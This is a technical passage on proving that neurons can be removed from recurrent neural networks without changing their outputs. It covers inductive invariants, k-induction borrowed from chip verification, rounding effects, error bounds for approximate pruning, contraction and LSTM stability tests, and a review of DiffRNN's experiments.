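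5. If step 4 dropped anything, go back to step 3.

Each query covers a single time step, so it can run on the snapshot network, which treats the stored state as an ordinary input.

Whenever a fact is dropped, another round is needed, because the proofs of other facts may have relied on it. Once a whole round drops nothing, the remaining facts together form an inductive invariant. The argument isn't circular, because each proof assumes the facts only at the previous time step.

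If the verifier answers every query, the procedure also ends with the largest inductive subset of the list, whatever order the queries run in. Suppose some of the facts on the list form an inductive invariant by themselves. Each of them passes its query while all of them are still on the list, so none of them can be the first to be removed, and they all stay.

### Two facts that need each other

Consider three neurons that start at zero, with every input $x$ between −1 and 1. A prime marks the value at the next step:

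$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a + c + x), \qquad b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.2a + 0.3b + x), \qquad c' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + 0.5c).$$

The output is $2a - b + 3c$. Interval arithmetic quickly gives loose bounds for this network because it doesn't account for $a$ and $b$ moving together. The bounds therefore allow $c$ to grow, and $c$ then feeds back into $a$.

| Step | Interval bound on $a$ | True maximum of $a$ | Interval bound on $c$ | True value of $c$ |
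|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.94 | 1.94 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 1.998 | 56.3 | 0 |

Simulation suggests that $a = b$ and $c = 0$, but neither fact is inductive alone. If we assume only $a = b$, the verifier can start from $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$ with an input of 0, which gives $a' = 1$ and $b' = 0$. If we assume only $c = 0$, it can start from $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which gives $c' = 1$. The network never reaches either of these starting states, but each assumption alone allows one of them.

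If we assume both facts, the sum for $a$ is $0.5a + x$, the sum for $b$ is $0.2a + 0.3a + x$, which is the same, and the sum for $c$ is $a - a = 0$. Both facts are therefore true at the next step, and both are true at the start, so they hold for sequences of any length. Deleting $b$ and $c$ leaves one neuron,

$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a + x),$$

with output $2a - a = a$. It never exceeds 2, because $0.5 \cdot 2 + 1 = 2$.

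Checking the initial state takes one evaluation, and Jacoby and colleagues call the corresponding check in RnnVerify trivial, but it is still necessary. If the network started with $c = 1$, the queries in step 3 would still pass, since they don't involve the initial state, but an input of 0 would immediately give $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. A constant non-zero neuron fails this check because its stored value starts at zero. For such a neuron, the induction has to begin one step later, with a proof that the fact is true after every possible first input.

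### Neurons that only look dead

Now add two neurons that also feed the output:

$$d' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1.8), \qquad e' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2).$$

$a$ can reach 1.75 after three steps and 1.875 after four. Since $d$ uses the previous value of $a$, it is zero for the first four steps and can reach 0.075 at the fifth. An engineer who relied on a proof that covers only four steps would therefore delete a neuron that the network needs.

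Random simulation is also likely to miss this. If each input is uniformly random, only about one five-step sequence in 190,000 makes $d$ positive. Five inputs of 1 in a row make it positive, so the simulation should include sequences that hold the inputs at their extremes.

Suppose the simulation misses it anyway, and the list contains $a = b$, $c = 0$, $a \le 2$, $d = 0$ and $e = 0$. In the first round, the verifier sets $a = 2$ and gets $d' = 0.2$, so it drops $d = 0$ from the list. The other four facts pass, and they pass again in the second round without $d = 0$. The engineer can delete $b$, $c$ and $e$, but has to keep $a$ and $d$.

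The proof for $e$ needs the right bound on $a$. The weaker bound $a \le 3$ is also inductive, because $0.5 \cdot 3 + 1 = 2.5$, but it allows $a = 3$ and therefore $e' = 1$. If the list contains only that bound, the procedure keeps $e$ even though it is dead. Simulation doesn't give the right bound directly, because the highest value it can reach is slightly below 2 and no bound below 2 is inductive. If $a \le 1.99$, for example, the next value can be 1.995. A practical list would therefore include several rounded-up bounds for each neuron.

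We can also prove that $e$ is dead without using a bound. If $e$ is zero now, then $a$ was at most 2 at the previous step. That means $a$ is at most 2 now, so $e$ will be zero at the next step too. This proof uses two steps instead of one. Chip verifiers call the general method $k$-induction. They assume the facts at $k$ consecutive steps, prove them at the next, and check the first $k$ steps separately. The query has to contain $k$ copies of the network, which is a small amount of unrolling.

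### The precedent in chip design

A circuit with memory stores bits in registers and updates them at every clock cycle, much as a recurrent network updates its hidden state. For circuits without memory, engineers could already prove that two signals were equal and use that fact to simplify the rest of the proof. Van Eijk extended this idea to circuits with memory in *Sequential Equivalence Checking without State Space Traversal*. The method was meant to prove, without exploring all the states the circuits can reach, that a circuit and its optimised version always give the same outputs. Van Eijk published a journal version, *Sequential equivalence checking based on structural similarities*, in 2000.

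The method starts by grouping signals that agree in the initial state. It assumes the signals in each group are equal during one clock cycle, checks whether they are still equal in the next, and splits any group that fails. It repeats this until no group splits, which takes at most $N + 1$ rounds for $N$ signals. In one example, the original circuit stores two bits and combines them with a logical AND, while the optimised circuit stores only the combined bit. The method proves that this bit always equals the AND of the original two.

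If the equalities don't settle the question, van Eijk's method adds signals that neither circuit contains and starts again. These signals exist only to make the proof work, like the bound $a \le 2$ in the proof for $e$.

On a standard set of benchmark circuits, the method matched an average of 85% of the original circuit's signals to signals in the optimised circuit. The average fell to 54% after further optimisation made the circuits less alike. The method failed on two circuits because the diagrams it used to represent logical functions became too large. Van Eijk attributes these failures to the technique used for single-step checks, not to the induction.

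A designer who knows that two signals are equal in every reachable state can remove one of them. Mishchenko and colleagues built this method into the circuit-design system ABC in 2008. On 20 industrial circuits with up to 26,000 registers, it reduced the number of registers by 12.9% and the area by 13.1% on average. On the largest academic benchmarks, both fell by more than 30%. Checking the results with a separate inductive prover took about twice as long as producing them.

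Later gains on commercial designs were smaller. Testa, Marakkalage and colleagues, in *Enabling Scalable Sequential Synthesis and Formal Verification in an Industrial Flow*, added several techniques to this method and tried it on ten designs. Area fell by 2.0% on average and 3.6% at most, and power use fell by 1.9% on average and 5.4% at most. They note that commercial tools mostly optimise only the logic between registers, because equivalence over many clock cycles is much harder to verify.

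In *Toward Exhaustive Sequential Redundancy Removal*, Dureja, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) report complete runs on circuits with up to 857,110 AND gates and 75,952 registers. They use $k$-induction for most candidates and slower, more general methods for those that induction can't settle.

These percentages don't predict how much of a neural network could be removed. Circuit designers duplicate logic to improve timing or make the circuit tolerate faults, and a circuit may contain features that are disabled in its current use. A trained network may contain nothing comparable.

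### The same loop for computer programs

*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) applies the same loop to Java programs. Houdini uses templates to generate possible facts about a program's variables, such as "this number is at least zero" or "this reference is never empty". A checker tests them all, Houdini removes the ones the checker refutes, and the cycle repeats until nothing changes. Some of the possible facts contradict each other, such as that a number is negative and that it isn't, but the checker refutes at least one of them.

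For a program of 36,000 lines, Houdini generated 25,703 candidates and kept 31%, many of them trivial. The run took 62 hours, though Flanagan and Leino had hoped for 16 so that it could finish overnight. They also built a prototype that first runs the program and discards candidates that fail, which greatly reduced the number left for the checker. Simulating a recurrent network likewise discards failing candidates before the checker runs.

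Houdini never combines two candidates A and B into "either A or B". Flanagan and Leino explain that this keeps the number of rounds proportional to the number of candidates, when it could otherwise be exponential, but also causes false alarms. This limit matters for ReLU networks. For example, one of the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is always zero, but which one changes with the sign of $x$, so the list of candidates would have to include "one of these two is zero" as a single fact. Sometimes a linear fact can replace it, such as that the two neurons sum to at most 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1.

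### What changes with real-valued states

Unlike bits, the values in a neural network are usually not exact. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the weights 0.2 and 0.3 add up to about 0.500000015, while 0.5 is stored exactly. As a result, $a$ and $b$ are no longer exactly equal, and $b$ can exceed $a$ by up to about 0.00000004.

In this network, an error in the other direction would be much worse. If rounding ever left $a$ larger than $b$ by 0.0000001, $c$ would become positive and add to $a$, which would widen the gap. While all three neurons stayed active, the gap would soon grow by about 40% per step, and with inputs of 1 it would pass 1 after about 50 steps. The single-neuron network doesn't amplify rounding errors this way. So the two networks agree in exact arithmetic, but on a computer the original's output could diverge from the function that the proof describes.

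Because of the same feedback, proving the facts only approximately would not fix the problem. If we assume that $a$ and $b$ differ by at most 0.01 and that $c$ is at most 0.01, then $c'$ can be 0.015, which exceeds the bound we assumed for $c$. In joint induction, each query has to prove the same fact that the others assume. A proof that a neuron stays below 0.01, like those NNSimplify used, would therefore leave a gap, because the next step assumes that the neuron is exactly zero.

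It is safer to substitute before calling a solver. We replace $b$ with $a$ and $c$ with 0 in the snapshot network and add up the weights as exact fractions. The sums for $a$ and $b$ then become the same formula, so we don't need a solver to show that they are equal. Chip verifiers also substitute, and Dureja and colleagues report that this often speeds up proofs by orders of magnitude because it leaves less logic to examine.

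Real values also take away a guarantee. For a circuit, $k$-induction can eventually prove every true fact if the verifier only considers runs that never repeat a state, because the number of states is finite. With real numbers, a run can continue forever without repeating one. Take two neurons that start at zero:

$$g' = \mathrm{ReLU}(2g), \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(g - 1).$$

$f$ and $g$ are both always zero. But for any $k$, the verifier can start from a positive $g$ so small that $f$ stays at zero for $k$ steps and only then becomes positive. So no $k$ is large enough to prove $f = 0$ by itself. If $g = 0$ is added to the list, the verifier can prove both facts in one step.

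Real values make the search easier in one respect. Two unrelated neurons almost never have the same non-zero value, so a few simulated steps with both active usually rule out equality, whereas two unrelated bits agree about half the time and can take many steps to tell apart. Simulation can also suggest linear combinations. For example, if the sampled values of $(a, b, c)$ all lie on one line through the origin, that line might be described by the equations $a - b = 0$ and $c = 0$. But any two independent combinations of these equations describe the same line, and if the procedure has to drop an equation, the choice of pair can affect which relations remain.

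### How many queries it takes

A layer of 128 neurons has 8,128 pairs, but the procedure doesn't have to compare them all. As in van Eijk's method, it can put possibly equal neurons in a group and compare each with one representative. If the number zero counts as an extra member, dead neurons are simply the ones in its group. There are then 129 members and at most 128 comparisons per round. In the worst case each round separates only one member from the rest, for a total of

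$$128 + 127 + \dots + 1 = 8{,}256$$

comparisons. An equality takes up to two queries, one for each direction in which it could fail, so the limit is 16,512. Bounds add one query each per round, and each bound that fails can cause another round.

For a single recurrent layer, each of these queries is a linear program if the input condition is linear, because the assumed facts are linear and the sum inside each neuron is a linear function of the input and the old state. One kind of query checks whether $c'$ can be positive. The other checks whether $a'$ can exceed $b'$, which happens exactly when the sum for $a$ is positive and larger than the sum for $b$. The number of queries and the time for each are polynomial, so the total time is too. At a tenth of a second per query, 16,512 queries would take about 28 minutes. The polynomial running time doesn't contradict the hardness results for recurrent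 networks, because the procedure may miss removable neurons.

The queries become hard again when other ReLU neurons lie between the assumed facts and the neuron being checked. This happens if the input first passes through feed-forward layers, if one recurrent layer feeds another, or if the proof uses $k$-induction with $k$ above 1. Timeouts are then a real risk. In the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou timed out on almost half of the candidate dead neurons.

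### How failures would show

A single timeout can prevent the removal of more than one neuron. Suppose the verifier ran out of time on $c = 0$ in the example, after it had already dropped $d = 0$. The list would still contain $a = b$, $a \le 2$ and $e = 0$. In the next round, a state with $c = 1$ is a counterexample to both $a = b$ and $a \le 2$. $e = 0$ survives that round, because the verifier still assumes $a \le 2$, but it fails in the one after, which leaves the list empty even though all of these facts were true.

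Dureja and colleagues describe this as an avalanche. Their tool starts with a low limit on solver effort per query and raises it in stages. Before it drops the candidates left unsolved at one limit, it saves the list so that it can restore them and try again at a higher limit. On industrial circuits, this let induction merge 5.2% more gates on average than running without limits, because a few very hard queries no longer held up the rest.

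As with RnnVerify, a counterexample doesn't prove that a fact is false, because it may start from an unreachable state. For $d$, the verifier could start from $a = 2$, which $a$ approaches but never reaches, even though $d$ can be positive. An engineer can look for a real violation by unrolling the network for a few steps from the initial state. This search finds one for $d$ within five steps but never finds one for $e$.

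| Sign | Likely cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search from the initial state also finds a violation | The fact is false | $d = 0$ | Keep the neuron |
| The query fails, but no search from the initial state finds a violation | The fact may be true but not inductive | $e = 0$ with only $a \le 3$ | Add a tighter bound or use $k$-induction |
| A query times out, and other facts fail in the following rounds | The lost fact supported the others | $c = 0$ | Restore the list and raise the time limit |
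| Every violation is tiny | The neurons are nearly equal, or rounding separates them | $a = b$ with 32-bit weights | Keep both neurons, or bound the error from merging them |

Running the network for one step from each counterexample state, and checking every other fact on the list, can also replace many queries with one evaluation of the network. The state satisfies all the current assumptions, so any fact that fails in that step would have failed its own query too.

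## What happens when the smaller network is only approximately the same?

Many neurons narrowly fail the tests for exact removal. For example, a neuron's output may stay between 0 and 0.02 instead of at exactly zero, or differ from its neighbour's by at most a thousandth. In a feed-forward network, an engineer can still remove such a neuron and bound the resulting error, as Lahav and Katz do with relaxed redundancy, because the error passes through a fixed number of layers. In a recurrent network, the removal adds a new error at every time step, and the state carries the old errors forward. Calculations below without a cited source are original derivations.

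### How the error accumulates

Suppose one step of the smaller network, given the same input, never makes the distance between two states more than $L$ times as large. Suppose also that the removal shifts the new state by at most $r$ when both networks start the step from the same state. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the two networks' states after $t$ steps, counting only the neurons they share. Then

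$$e_t \le L\,e_{t-1} + r, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

The first term is the old error after one more step, and the second is the new error. Substituting repeatedly gives $r(1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1})$, so

$$e_t \le r\,\frac{1-L^t}{1-L} \quad (L \ne 1), \qquad e_t \le r\,t \quad (L = 1).$$

If $L$ is below 1, the error never exceeds $r/(1-L)$, however long the sequence is.

If a verifier has shown that a neuron's value stays in $[0, 0.02]$, replacing the neuron with the constant 0.01 introduces an error of at most 0.01. If the neuron's outgoing recurrent weights form a vector of length 1, the sums in the layer move by a distance of at most 0.01. ReLU and tanh never enlarge a difference, so $r = 0.01$. The first step needs no correction because the initial stored value of zero is also within 0.01 of the constant.

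| $L$ | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.199 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | None |
| 1.05 | 0.01 | 0.126 | 26.1 | None |

A network can come arbitrarily close to these limits. If a neuron keeps 95% of its value at each step and the removed neuron always feeds it 0.02, its error approaches 0.2, but the errors mostly cancel if the removed neuron varies evenly around 0.01. For $L = 1.05$, the bound soon becomes useless. The values in a tanh layer lie between −1 and 1, so two states of 128 neurons are always within $2\sqrt{128} \approx 22.6$ of each other, which is already tighter than a bound of 26.

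The recursion also covers neurons that nearly equal a linear combination of others. If $h_R = A\,h_K + a$ holds up to an error of length $\rho$, then $r$ is at most $\rho$ times the largest factor by which $H_{KR}$ can stretch a vector. In all these cases, $L$ describes the smaller network but $r$ depends only on states that the original network reaches, so the verifier does not need to determine which states the smaller network reaches.

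### Old proofs may fail in the new network

The smaller network does reach different states, though, and a fact about the original may be false there. Consider three neurons that start at zero, with every input between −1 and 1:

$$k_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.02\,x_t), \quad a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,a_{t-1} - k_{t-1} + x_t), \quad e_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{t-1} - 1.97).$$

The condition $0.5a - k \le 0.96$ is an inductive invariant, so $a$ never exceeds $0.96 + 1 = 1.96$. Therefore $e$ is dead.

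If every input is 1, replacing $k$ with 0.01 makes $a$ approach $(1 - 0.01)/0.5 = 1.98$ instead of 1.96. From the ninth step on, $e$ is positive and can come close to 0.01. If $e$ feeds the output with a weight of 100, the output error can come close to 1, although $e$ never affected the original network's output. Deleting $e$ before replacing $k$ would have avoided this error.

Safety proofs can fail the same way. If 1.97 were a safety limit for $a$, the original network would stay within it but the smaller one would exceed it. Here $L = 0.5$ and $r = 0.01$, so the error in $a$ is at most 0.02. A safety proof for the original network therefore also holds for the smaller network if it shows that $a$ stays at least 0.02 below the limit.

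### How to prove that a network contracts

The limit $r/(1-L)$ exists only if $L$ is below 1. The smaller network is then contracting, which means that two different states given the same inputs move closer at every step. For a plain layer with ReLU or tanh, the simplest test is whether the largest factor by which the recurrent matrix $H$ can stretch a vector is below 1. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, credit a 1994 paper with this condition, while *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) traces it to work on echo state networks in 2001. The rotating two-neuron network from the discussion of approximation errors passes because its largest factor is 0.849, so an error of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.066.

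Some contracting networks fail this test. Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a ReLU network with the weights

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

which can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.44. They measure distance differently, as $\sqrt{d_1^2 + 10\,d_2^2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences in the two neurons. This distance shrinks by at least 2.6% at every step. Revay and Manchester call such a measure a contraction metric, or a differential Lyapunov function. Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, it assigns a number to the difference between two nearby states. For a network that is already trained, a semidefinite program can search for suitable weights on the neurons.

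The choice of weights affects the error bound. If the removal adds 0.01 to the second neuron at each step, a weight of 10 gives a limit of 1.2, and a weight of 30 gives 0.53. A third approach uses the absolute values of the recurrent weights to bound each neuron's error separately. The bound settles at $0.01/(1 - 0.8) = 0.05$ for the second neuron and $0.05/(1 - 0.8) = 0.25$ for the first. The actual errors come arbitrarily close to these bounds if both neurons stay active. *RNNs of RNNs* derives a related condition from absolute weights and notes that it is easy to check.

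| Network | Largest stretch of $H$ | Largest eigenvalue of the absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating network | 0.849 (passes) | 1.2 (fails) |
| Revay and Manchester's example | 1.44 (fails) | 0.8 (passes) |

The rotating network fails the second test because taking absolute values removes the signs that let the differences partly cancel. Interval arithmetic failed on it for the same reason. Each test is sufficient but not necessary, so an engineer can try several and use the best bound.

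Over a fixed horizon, the output error can be bounded even if the network doesn't contract. Let $s_j$ be the largest factor by which a change in the smaller network's state can affect the output $j$ steps later. Adding up the effects of the errors from every step bounds the output error after $t$ steps by $r(s_0 + s_1 + \dots + s_{t-1})$, plus any error from the removed neuron's direct contribution to the output. Hamelbeck and Schiffer include the initial state in their sensitivity bound, so their method could supply these factors by solving one semidefinite program for each $j$.

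### Stability tests for LSTMs

An LSTM needs a different test because its gates multiply the state. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition for incremental input-to-state stability. In a system with this property, the effect of different starting states fades, and a small difference between two input sequences causes only a bounded difference between the states. The states may still move apart for a few steps before they converge.

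Let $F$, $I$ and $O$ be upper bounds on the forget, input and output gates, let $G$ bound the size of the new content, and let $T$ bound the size of $\tanh(c_t)$. Let $U_f$, $U_i$, $U_o$ and $U_c$ be the recurrent weights into the three gates and the new content, and let $\|U\|$ be the largest stretch factor of a matrix $U$. The LSTM passes if both eigenvalues of the following matrix are smaller than 1 in size:

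$$\begin{pmatrix} F & \alpha \\ OF & O\alpha + \tfrac14 T\|U_o\| \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|U_f\|}{4}\cdot\frac{IG}{1-F} + I\,\|U_c\| + \frac{\|U_i\|}{4}\,G.$$

If two runs have cell states that differ by $p$ and hidden states that differ by $q$, their next cell states differ by at most $Fp + \alpha q$. The three terms in $\alpha$ account for the effects of $q$ through the forget gate, the new content and the input gate. The factor $\tfrac14$ is the maximum slope of the sigmoid, and $IG/(1-F)$ bounds the cell state. The matrix's second row bounds the next difference between the hidden states in the same way. For an approximate removal, this matrix replaces $L$ in the recursion.

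The test becomes much stricter as the forget gate opens. Suppose $I$, $O$ and $G$ are all 0.9 and the four recurrent matrices have the same stretch factor. With $F = 0.6$ that factor must be below about 0.26, and with $F = 0.9$ it must be below 0.035.

Part of this strictness is avoidable. Terzi and colleagues compute $F$ as the sigmoid of a sum of absolute values, including that of the bias. A forget gate with a bias of −5 and small weights is always nearly shut, but their formula gives it a bound of at least 0.993. An interval bound on the gate's signed sum would be much tighter.

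Control engineers have extended these tests. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) gives conditions for incremental stability in multi-layer LSTMs and enforces them while training on data from a brake-by-wire system. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) constructs an explicit Lyapunov function for the difference between two runs of any LSTM that passes the matrix test. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) covers a broader class of recurrent networks.

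Ordinary input-to-state stability bounds the state but doesn't guarantee that two runs converge, so it isn't enough to bound the error from removing part of the network. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) gives a condition for this weaker property. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes the corresponding condition from Terzi and colleagues and also covers incremental stability.

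### What a contracting network gives up

An error and the trace of an old input are both differences between states, so a contracting network loses them at the same rate. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found an LSTM cell that kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters. With $L = 0.95$, any difference shrinks to less than 0.001% of its size over 230 steps. Keeping half of it would require $L$ to be at least 0.997, which would raise the limit on the error in the earlier example from 0.2 to more than 3.

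Miller and Hardt show that a feed-forward network given only the last $k$ inputs can approximate a contracting network, because the effect of older inputs fades. Suppose one step from the zero state never moves the state by more than 1. Then the last 8 inputs are enough to get within 0.01 of the true state when $L = 0.5$, and the last 149 are enough when $L = 0.95$.

This also helps with verification. The approximation starts from the zero state and runs for $k$ steps, just as an unrolled network does. So if the same input condition applies at every step, and a proof for the first $k$ steps leaves enough margin for the approximation error, the proof extends to every later step.

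Miller and Hardt trained networks with and without the stability constraint to measure how much it hurts performance. Lower numbers are better in every row except slot filling, where the network labels the words in a travel request.

| Task | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
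| Predicting characters (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Predicting music (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot filling (F1 score) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |

Plain networks lost almost nothing. The LSTMs lost their whole advantage over plain networks at predicting characters and about a third of it at predicting words. Part of the loss may come from the constraint, which Miller and Hardt call fairly restrictive. If the largest forget gate value is 0.9, the absolute values of the recurrent weights into each forget gate must sum to less than 0.01. Part may also come from the training settings, which they chose for the unconstrained networks and didn't retune for the stable ones.

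They argue that the unconstrained LSTMs are also stable in practice. In a gradient search for the worst pair of hidden states on real text, the differences between the states shrank over about 80 steps for the character model and 100 for the word model. But a search can miss the worst pair, and the result applies only to inputs like those in the data, so it can't replace a certificate.

A more flexible test does less harm to training and accuracy. Revay and Manchester train the network and its contraction metric together. In their simulated example, limiting the stretch factor made training much harder, but their own constraint didn't. When they predicted the movement of a person's left leg from the other limbs, their networks were almost always more accurate than those with a limited stretch factor, and some unconstrained networks became unstable.

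An engineer may not need contraction over all states. With no input, the single neuron $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ has stable values near 0.96 and −0.96, so it can store one bit forever. It isn't contracting over all states, because two states on either side of zero can move apart. But if its value starts in $[0.9, 1]$ and the inputs stay between −0.2 and 0.2, it never leaves that interval, and differences there shrink to at most 0.31 of their size at each step. An error of 0.01 per step then adds up to less than 0.015, and the stored bit survives. However, if an input is near the threshold for switching the neuron, even a tiny error can change the bit.

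### Gates that are nearly always open or shut

Sigmoid and tanh are not exactly linear on any interval, and a sigmoid gate never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so Lahav and Katz's phase redundancy has no exact counterpart in an LSTM. If a gate hardly varies, an engineer can replace it with a constant and remove its weights, but the smaller network will only approximate the original.

The forget gate is the riskiest gate to replace with a constant. Suppose a forget gate varies between 0.9 and 0.98, and an engineer fixes it at 0.94. Each step adds an error of up to 0.04 times the cell's value, and 94% of the earlier error carries over. The total error can reach $0.04/0.06$, or two thirds, of the cell's largest value. This happens if the true gate is always 0.98 and the cell receives the same small amount at each step. The original cell builds up to 50 times that amount, and the new one to 16.7 times.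 A gate of 0.98 halves a stored value in about 34 steps, and a gate of 0.94 does so in about 11.

An input gate that stays between 0 and 0.02 is safer to replace with a constant. Setting it to 0.01 adds an error of at most 0.01 per step, because the new content lies between −1 and 1. With a constant forget gate of 0.94, these errors add up to at most 0.17.

Karpathy and colleagues measured how often gates come close to 0 or 1, calling a gate saturated when its value is below 0.1 or above 0.9. In LSTMs trained on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code, several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and none were consistently below 0.1. No output gate was consistently above 0.9 or below 0.1. In every model Karpathy and colleagues trained, first-layer gates of all kinds were saturated much less often than gates in later layers. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal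 Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) reports the same for the first layer of an LSTM that classifies radio signals.

Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, looked at the first decoder layer of a translation model and found most input and forget gate values near 0.5. They then trained networks with these gates pushed towards 0 or 1. This did not reduce accuracy, and it improved perplexity on a standard language test from 57.3 to 56.1. Pushing the output gates as well made the results worse. A gate pushed towards 0 or 1 may still switch between open and shut, so an engineer can't replace it with a constant.

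The gates that are almost always open are therefore forget gates, where substituting a constant can cause the largest errors. A threshold of 0.9 is too coarse to identify safe replacements, because over 100 steps a gate fixed at 0.9 keeps 0.003% of a stored value, while one fixed at 0.999 keeps 90%. These measurements all come from samples of data, so a verifier would still have to prove a range for each gate's values.

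In a Mamba-2 layer, the factor $\alpha_t$ acts as the forget gate. Two runs with the same inputs have the same $\alpha_t$, so the layer multiplies the difference between their states by $\alpha_t$. $L$ is therefore the largest value $\alpha_t$ can take. In a stack of layers, however, removing part of one layer changes the next layer's inputs, and so its $\alpha_t$. Linear models with fixed coefficients avoid this problem, and for them a method called balanced truncation bounds the error in advance.

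### Pruning first and checking afterwards

An engineer can prune by any rule that works well in practice and then compare the result with the original network, instead of proving each removal in advance. *Structured Sparsification of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) prunes the weights of an LSTM in groups that correspond to gates. A gate that has lost all its incoming weights depends only on its bias, so its value is constant. The gates that became constant varied between language tasks. The pruned network should also be easier to verify, because multiplying by a constant gate is a linear operation.

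The pruning does not guarantee that the outputs stay close to the original's. Mohammadinejad and colleagues note that compression research typically compares networks by their average squared error on sampled inputs, which does not measure the worst case. Accuracy is even weaker evidence, since two networks that are each 95% accurate can disagree on 10% of inputs. Li and colleagues report that some of their compressed LSTMs scored better than the uncompressed baselines, which means that the outputs had changed.

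The main technical problem for DiffRNN, Mohammadinejad and colleagues' tool for comparing two recurrent networks, was the activation function. Suppose a neuron's sum $x$ lies between −4 and 4 in the first network and is larger by up to 0.1 in the second. If the verifier bounds the two sigmoids separately and subtracts, its upper bound on their difference is 0.97. DiffRNN bounds the difference $\sigma(x + d) - \sigma(x)$ directly, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $d$ is the difference between the sums. For a fixed positive $d$, the difference between the sigmoids is largest at $x = -d/2$, so the true maximum here is 0.025. A short list of cases gives the exact range of this difference for any intervals of $x$ and $d$.

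For LSTMs, DiffRNN has to bound differences between products, such as a gate times a cell state. It uses a numerical optimiser to estimate the largest and smallest values. Because these estimates may be slightly wrong, a solver called dReal checks them, and DiffRNN widens the bounds until the check succeeds.

In the experiments, the second network was a copy of the first with its weights rounded from 32 bits to 16. The inputs were regions around 100 test samples. In one version, every input number could change by 1% of its range; in the other, three randomly chosen input numbers could take any value. The table combines the two versions, which gives 200 queries per network structure.

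| Network | Data | Steps | Neurons | Allowed difference | Proved by DiffRNN | Proved by POPQORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Handwritten digits | 4 | 128 | 1 | 200 | 54 |
| Plain | Handwritten digits | 7 | 32 | 1 | 157 | 15 |
| Plain | Handwritten digits | 14 | 8 | 1 | 145 | 72 |
| Plain | Human activity | 3 | 32 | 2 | 200 | 159 |
| Plain | Human activity | 3 | 128 | 2 | 200 | 172 |
| Plain | Human activity | 11 | 8 | 2 | 198 | 147 |
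| LSTM | Human activity | 3 | 32 | 0.1 | 200 | 0 |
| LSTM | Human activity | 3 | 64 | 0.1 | 200 | 0 |
| LSTM | Human activity | 11 | 8 | 0.1 | 200 | 0 |

For the digit networks, DiffRNN's results add up to 502 proofs out of 600. POPQORN's add up to 141, although the paper's text gives 156. The reported average times for LSTMs are about 3 to 10 hours, which exceeds the limit of 30 minutes per query, so they may be totals for 100 queries.

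DiffRNN failed on every LSTM for handwritten digits, with 4, 7 or 14 steps. Mohammadinejad and colleagues explain that the difference intervals became loose after two steps. They say the tool can handle at most one recurrent layer and about 20 steps. Because DiffRNN tracks each neuron's difference separately, its bounds can grow even on a contracting network, as they would on the rotating one.

The experiments provide little evidence about removing neurons. Rounding to 16 bits usually changes a weight by less than 0.05%, so the true differences in output were probably far below the allowed 1 or 2. Deleting a neuron is a much larger change. Mohammadinejad and colleagues list neuron removal among the compression methods that need such checks, but they didn't test it. Also, an allowed difference of 1 guarantees the same class only where the original network's top score exceeds the next highest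 by more than 2.

For longer sequences, an engineer could combine a one-step comparison with a proof of contraction. The verifier first finds an invariant set for the original network, then runs both networks for one step from the same state in that set and bounds the difference between the results by $r$. If the pruned network is contracting with factor $L$, the state error is at most $r/(1-L)$ for sequences of any length. The VNN-LIB 2.0 format could express the one-step comparison, since it supports several networks in one query.

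This works only while the neurons of the two networks still correspond. Pruning is usually followed by retraining, which can change what each remaining neuron stores. If it does, the same state means different things in the two networks, and the one-step difference $r$ can become large even if the outputs still agree. In that case a verifier has to compare the outputs over a fixed number of steps or find a new relation between the two sets of states.

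## Which recurrent models can already be reduced with a guarantee?

Linear recurrences, weighted automata and finite-state machines can all be minimised exactly in polynomial time, without a verifier. They are simpler than ReLU networks, for which no algorithm can find the smallest equivalent in every case. A trained network is rarely one of these three kinds of model. State space layers come closest, because they update their state without an activation function. Worked examples and derivations below are original unless a source is named.

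### Exact reduction of a linear recurrence

A linear recurrence is a recurrent layer with no activation function:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

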